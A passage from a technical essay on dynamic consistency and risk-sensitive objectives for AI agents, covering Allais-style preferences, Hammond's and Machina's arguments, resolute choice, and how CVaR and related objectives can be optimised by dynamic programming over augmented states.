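Suppose an agent has the common preferences and the run has two stages. With probability 0.89, the run ends with nothing. Otherwise the agent chooses between a sure 100 million and a gamble that pays 500 million with probability 10/11. Planning to take the sure amount gives lottery C, and planning to gamble gives lottery D. The agent prefers D to C, so at the start it plans to gamble.

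If the run instead pays 100 million when it ends early, the two plans give A and B, and the agent plans to take the sure amount. But once the agent reaches the choice, it has the same two options in both versions. If it considers only the outcomes that are still possible, it must choose the same option in both, so it abandons its plan in one of them. An agent that likes certainty will take the 100 million, contrary to its plan in the version where ending early pays nothing.

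An agent is dynamically consistent if, when it reaches a decision, it still prefers the choice it preferred at the start. Rodriguez-Soto's agent seemed to violate this when it changed its mind about a gamble after receiving 10, but the conflict disappeared once the agent counted the 10. Here the agent has received nothing before it chooses, so adding the accrued return to the state changes nothing. The two versions differ only in what would have happened if the run had ended early.

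Foresight doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose the agent knows that it will take the sure 100 million if offered it. Because it prefers D to C, it will pay a small fee at the start to have the sure option removed. It ends up with D minus the fee, although it could have had D for free by gambling when the time came. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, defends the axioms with similar cases, in which an agent that knows the whole decision problem in advance still pays for something it could have kept for free. He argues that one such case gives compelling support for independence, given completeness and transitivity.

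### Hammond's argument

The economist Peter Hammond turned the link between consistent behaviour and independence into a general argument in 1988. He considers all finite decision trees, which consist of decisions, chance events and final outcomes. His argument needs three assumptions:

- The agent has a way of behaving in every such tree.
- It behaves the same way at a decision whether the tree starts there or the decision comes later in a larger tree.
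- The lotteries it ends up choosing depend only on which lotteries are available, and the order of decisions and chance events makes no difference.

Suppose the agent chooses X over Y when that is its only decision. Now suppose the decision is part of a larger tree, where the agent reaches it with probability p and otherwise gets Z. By the second assumption, the agent still chooses X, so the larger tree gives it pX + (1 − p)Z. If it instead chooses at the start between pX + (1 − p)Z and pY + (1 − p)Z, the same lotteries are available, so by the third assumption it chooses pX + (1 − p)Z, as the independence axiom requires.

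In his 2022 version, Hammond describes such an agent as avoiding "predictably regrettable" consequences. These are the results of mistakes the agent could have recognised beforehand, not bad luck after a sensible gamble. He proves that an agent can behave this way in every decision tree only if its preferences are complete and transitive and satisfy independence. They need not be continuous, so a robot that always puts safety before speed can meet these conditions without having an ordinary utility function.

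Completeness follows easily in this argument because an agent facing a decision has to do something, even if that is to abstain, and Hammond infers its preferences from what it does. A patient who cannot compare relief with comfort but picks a drug anyway therefore counts as having compared them.

Hammond's proof of independence depends on the second assumption, which rules out caring about what else could have happened. An agent with Allais's preferences does care about this, so it has reason to reject the assumption. The proof therefore shows what an agent must give up to violate the axiom, but it can't persuade an agent that is willing to give that up.

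### Do risks already borne still matter?

Machina, who gave the example of the mother with one treat, rejects the second assumption. He holds that a risk the agent has run remains relevant even if the bad or good result never came. The mother who has tossed her coin gives the treat to the winner because the toss took place. When such an agent reaches a choice between X and Y, it chooses according to which of pX + (1 − p)Z and pY + (1 − p)Z it preferred at the start, where Z is what it would have got elsewhere in the tree. It therefore always carries out its plan and has no reason to pay to remove options.

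This reply is coherent, but to apply the rule in general, the agent has to remember the probability of every branch it did not enter and what it would have done there. Two agents with the same accrued return and the same future may have to act differently because of events that never happened. The designer must also decide when the tree began, since a household robot could count the risks of this task, this day or its whole working life.

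In long runs, Machina's agent may become hard to tell apart from one that obeys the axiom. Border and Segal (1994), in *Dynamic Consistency Implies Approximately Expected Utility Preferences*, prove that if preferences are dynamically consistent in Machina's sense and also differentiable, they come arbitrarily close to expected utility after an event of low probability. Roughly, let V be the agent's score for a whole lottery. If it reaches a choice with a small probability p, then

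V(pX + (1 − p)Z) ≈ V(Z) + p · (E[v(X)] − E[v(Z)])

for some function v that depends on Z, because a smooth function looks like a straight line over a short distance. The agent therefore ranks its options by E[v(X)], which is an expected utility. After 20 tosses of a fair coin, any particular sequence has a probability below one in a million, so an agent in a random environment soon reaches such situations. The function v still depends on what could have happened, so agents with different pasts may maximise different utilities.

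### Can an agent simply stick to its plan?

The philosopher Edward McClennen gave another reply, known as resolute choice. The agent chooses the best plan at the start and carries it out, even if it would choose differently by considering only what can still happen. In the two-stage example, McClennen's agent and Machina's both gamble, and neither pays the fee. Machina's agent gambles because it still prefers the gamble when it reaches the choice, while McClennen's gambles because it planned to.

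The obvious objection to resolute choice is that a plan is binding only as long as there is a reason to follow it. If the sure 100 million now looks better, and nobody else depends on the plan, it's unclear why the agent should act on an earlier preference instead of the present one. Gustafsson rejects resolute choice and holds that its problems become apparent once someone spells it out in detail.

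The objection has less force for a trained program, because a fixed policy carries out its plan without revising it. A program that replans after every step, as tree search does, will follow the original plan only if the designer makes it keep the original objective. It is harder to decide whose preferences should count. A patient may approve a risky treatment plan in January and refuse its next step in March, and the fact that the policy was optimal under the patient's January preferences gives the clinic no reason to overrule the refusal.

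A designer can therefore reject the independence axiom without exposing the agent to the fee, as long as the agent either remembers the risks it has run or commits to its plan. An agent that does neither can repeatedly pay to change its plan.

### The average of the worst outcomes

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average of the worst fraction α of outcomes, is a common objective in reinforcement learning for agents that should avoid disasters. With α = 1 it is the ordinary average, and a smaller α makes the agent more cautious. An earlier example showed that CVaR violates the independence axiom, and a small change to that example makes the agent change its preference.

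Suppose an agent maximizes CVaR with α = ½, the average of the worst half of its returns. A coin toss either ends the run with a return of 20 or leads to a choice between a sure 4 and a gamble on 0 or 10 with equal chance. If the agent plans to take the 4, the worst half of its returns are all 4. If it plans to gamble, the worst half consists of equal parts 0 and 10, which average 5, so it plans to gamble. But if it applies CVaR afresh when it reaches the choice, the worst half of the gamble's returns are all 0, so it prefers the sure 4.

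An algorithm that works backwards with CVaR at each state would choose the 4 and miss the better plan. The way around this is the formula

CVaR = max over b of b − E[max(b − Z, 0)] / α.

Here Z is the return or, if there are several objectives, the utility u(G) of the return vector. The number b is a threshold, and E[max(b − Z, 0)] is the average amount by which Z falls short of it. The best b is the value that separates the worst share α from the rest. Subtracting the average shortfall within that share from b then leaves the average of the worst outcomes. For the two plans, the expression after "max over b of" takes these values:

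| b | Take the 4 | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 10 | 4 | 5 |
| 20 | 4 | 5 |
| 25 | −1 | 0 |

The highest value in each column is the plan's CVaR. For any fixed b, the best plan maximizes expected utility under the utility function −max(b − u(g), 0), so the agent can find it by working backwards over augmented states. The designer repeats this for many values of b and keeps the plan with the highest score, which here is to gamble.

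The agent can also use the threshold to carry out the plan. If it keeps b = 10 when it reaches the choice, it gambles, because the sure 4 has a shortfall of 6 and the gamble has an average shortfall of 5. Machina's agent generally has to remember the whole tree, but a CVaR agent needs only this one number to account for what might have happened elsewhere. An agent that instead chooses a new b at that point will take the sure 4 and abandon its plan. If it foresaw this at the start, it would pay any fee below 1 to have the sure option removed.

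Alternating between improving the plan for the current b and improving b for the current plan saves effort, but it can get stuck. If b starts at 4, the best plan is to take the 4, and no other b does better for that plan. The search then ends with a CVaR of 4 instead of 5.

Ávila Pires and colleagues build on a method that Bäuerle and Ott introduced in 2011. With a single objective, their agent starts with a stock of −b, so the stock tracks how far the agent is from the threshold b. Its utility is min(x, 0), where x is the stock plus the future return. Solving the problem once for every stock covers all thresholds, and a search over a grid of starting stocks then finds the best one. They leave the range of the grid to the designer, but the best b never needs to lie outside the range of possible returns, because it separates the worst outcomes from the rest.

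Small values of α require a very accurate solution, because the formula divides by α. Suppose an agent accepts a 1% risk of losing 10 when it could have had a sure 0. Whatever b is, its average shortfall is at most 0.1 above the lowest possible, but its CVaR for α = 1% is −10 instead of 0. Ávila Pires and colleagues say that a policy within ε of the best average shortfall, with a grid of step ε, loses at most 4ε of CVaR, which would be 0.4 here rather than the actual 10. To get such a guarantee, the designer has to reduce the permitted error in the shortfall in proportion to α.

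### Which objectives allow planning backwards?

Ávila Pires and colleagues also identify the conditions an objective must satisfy for their distributional dynamic programming to work in every environment. The main condition, "indifference to mixtures", resembles independence. If one way of continuing is at least as good as another in every augmented state, it must still be at least as good when chance decides which of those states the agent starts in. The earlier condition on multiplying outcomes by the discount factor must also hold. They prove that if either condition fails, choosing the best-looking action at each step gives a suboptimal policy in some environment.

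CVaR fails the condition on mixtures. In the example, taking the 4 is better after one result of the coin toss and makes no difference after the other, but it is worse from the start. Every expected utility satisfies this condition, although not always the one on discounting. For runs that never end, their guarantee also requires that the score not change too steeply. The table shows what they can guarantee for several utility functions, where x is again the stock plus the future return:

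| Goal | Utility | Guaranteed for |
|---|---|---|
| High average return | x | limited runs, and endless runs with discounting |
| Small average distance from a target | −\|x\| | limited runs, and endless runs with discounting |
| Small average shortfall below b, for CVaR | min(x, 0) | limited runs, and endless runs with discounting |
| Small average squared distance from a target | −x² | limited runs |
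| High probability of beating a target | 1 if x > 0, otherwise 0 | limited runs |
| High probability of beating a target by a margin c | 1 if x > c, otherwise 0 | limited runs without discounting |

The condition on mixtures is slightly weaker than independence, so some objectives that are not expected utilities also satisfy it. One is the score mentioned earlier that is 1 if the return is certain not to be negative and 0 otherwise. It ranks a sure 1 above a sure −1, but if each has an even chance of being replaced by −5, both score 0. This violates independence because mixing turns a preference into a tie. Mixing never reverses a preference under this score, though, so an agent that later does what looks best at that point cannot make its plan worse. Ávila Pires and colleagues leave open whether any objective of this kind works for endless runs with discounting.

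Other objectives that fail the condition can be split up as CVaR can. Variance is the smallest average squared distance from any number b, so the average return minus a penalty λ for variance equals

max over b of E[Z − λ(Z − b)²],

and each fixed b again gives an expected-utility problem. Kato and colleagues describe an earlier algorithm by Xie and others that uses an extra variable in a similar way, alternating between it and the policy.

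The average of the *best* share α of outcomes needs more care. Ávila Pires and colleagues recommend it for problems such as searching for new algorithms, where one excellent result is valuable and the user can throw the poor ones away. Its formula takes a minimum instead of a maximum:

min over b of b + E[max(Z − b, 0)] / α.

When the criterion takes a minimum over b, choosing randomly between two plans can beat both. Let α = ½, and suppose one plan gives a sure 5 and the other gives 10 with probability ¼ and otherwise 0. The best half of the outcomes averages 5 under each plan. An agent that chooses the sure 5 with probability ⅓ and the gamble otherwise gets 10 with probability ⅙, 5 with probability ⅓ and 0 with probability ½, so its best half averages 6.67. The two plans tie at b = 10/3, which solves the problem, but an algorithm that picks just one of them gets only 5. To reach 6.67, it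 must also find the right odds for choosing between them.
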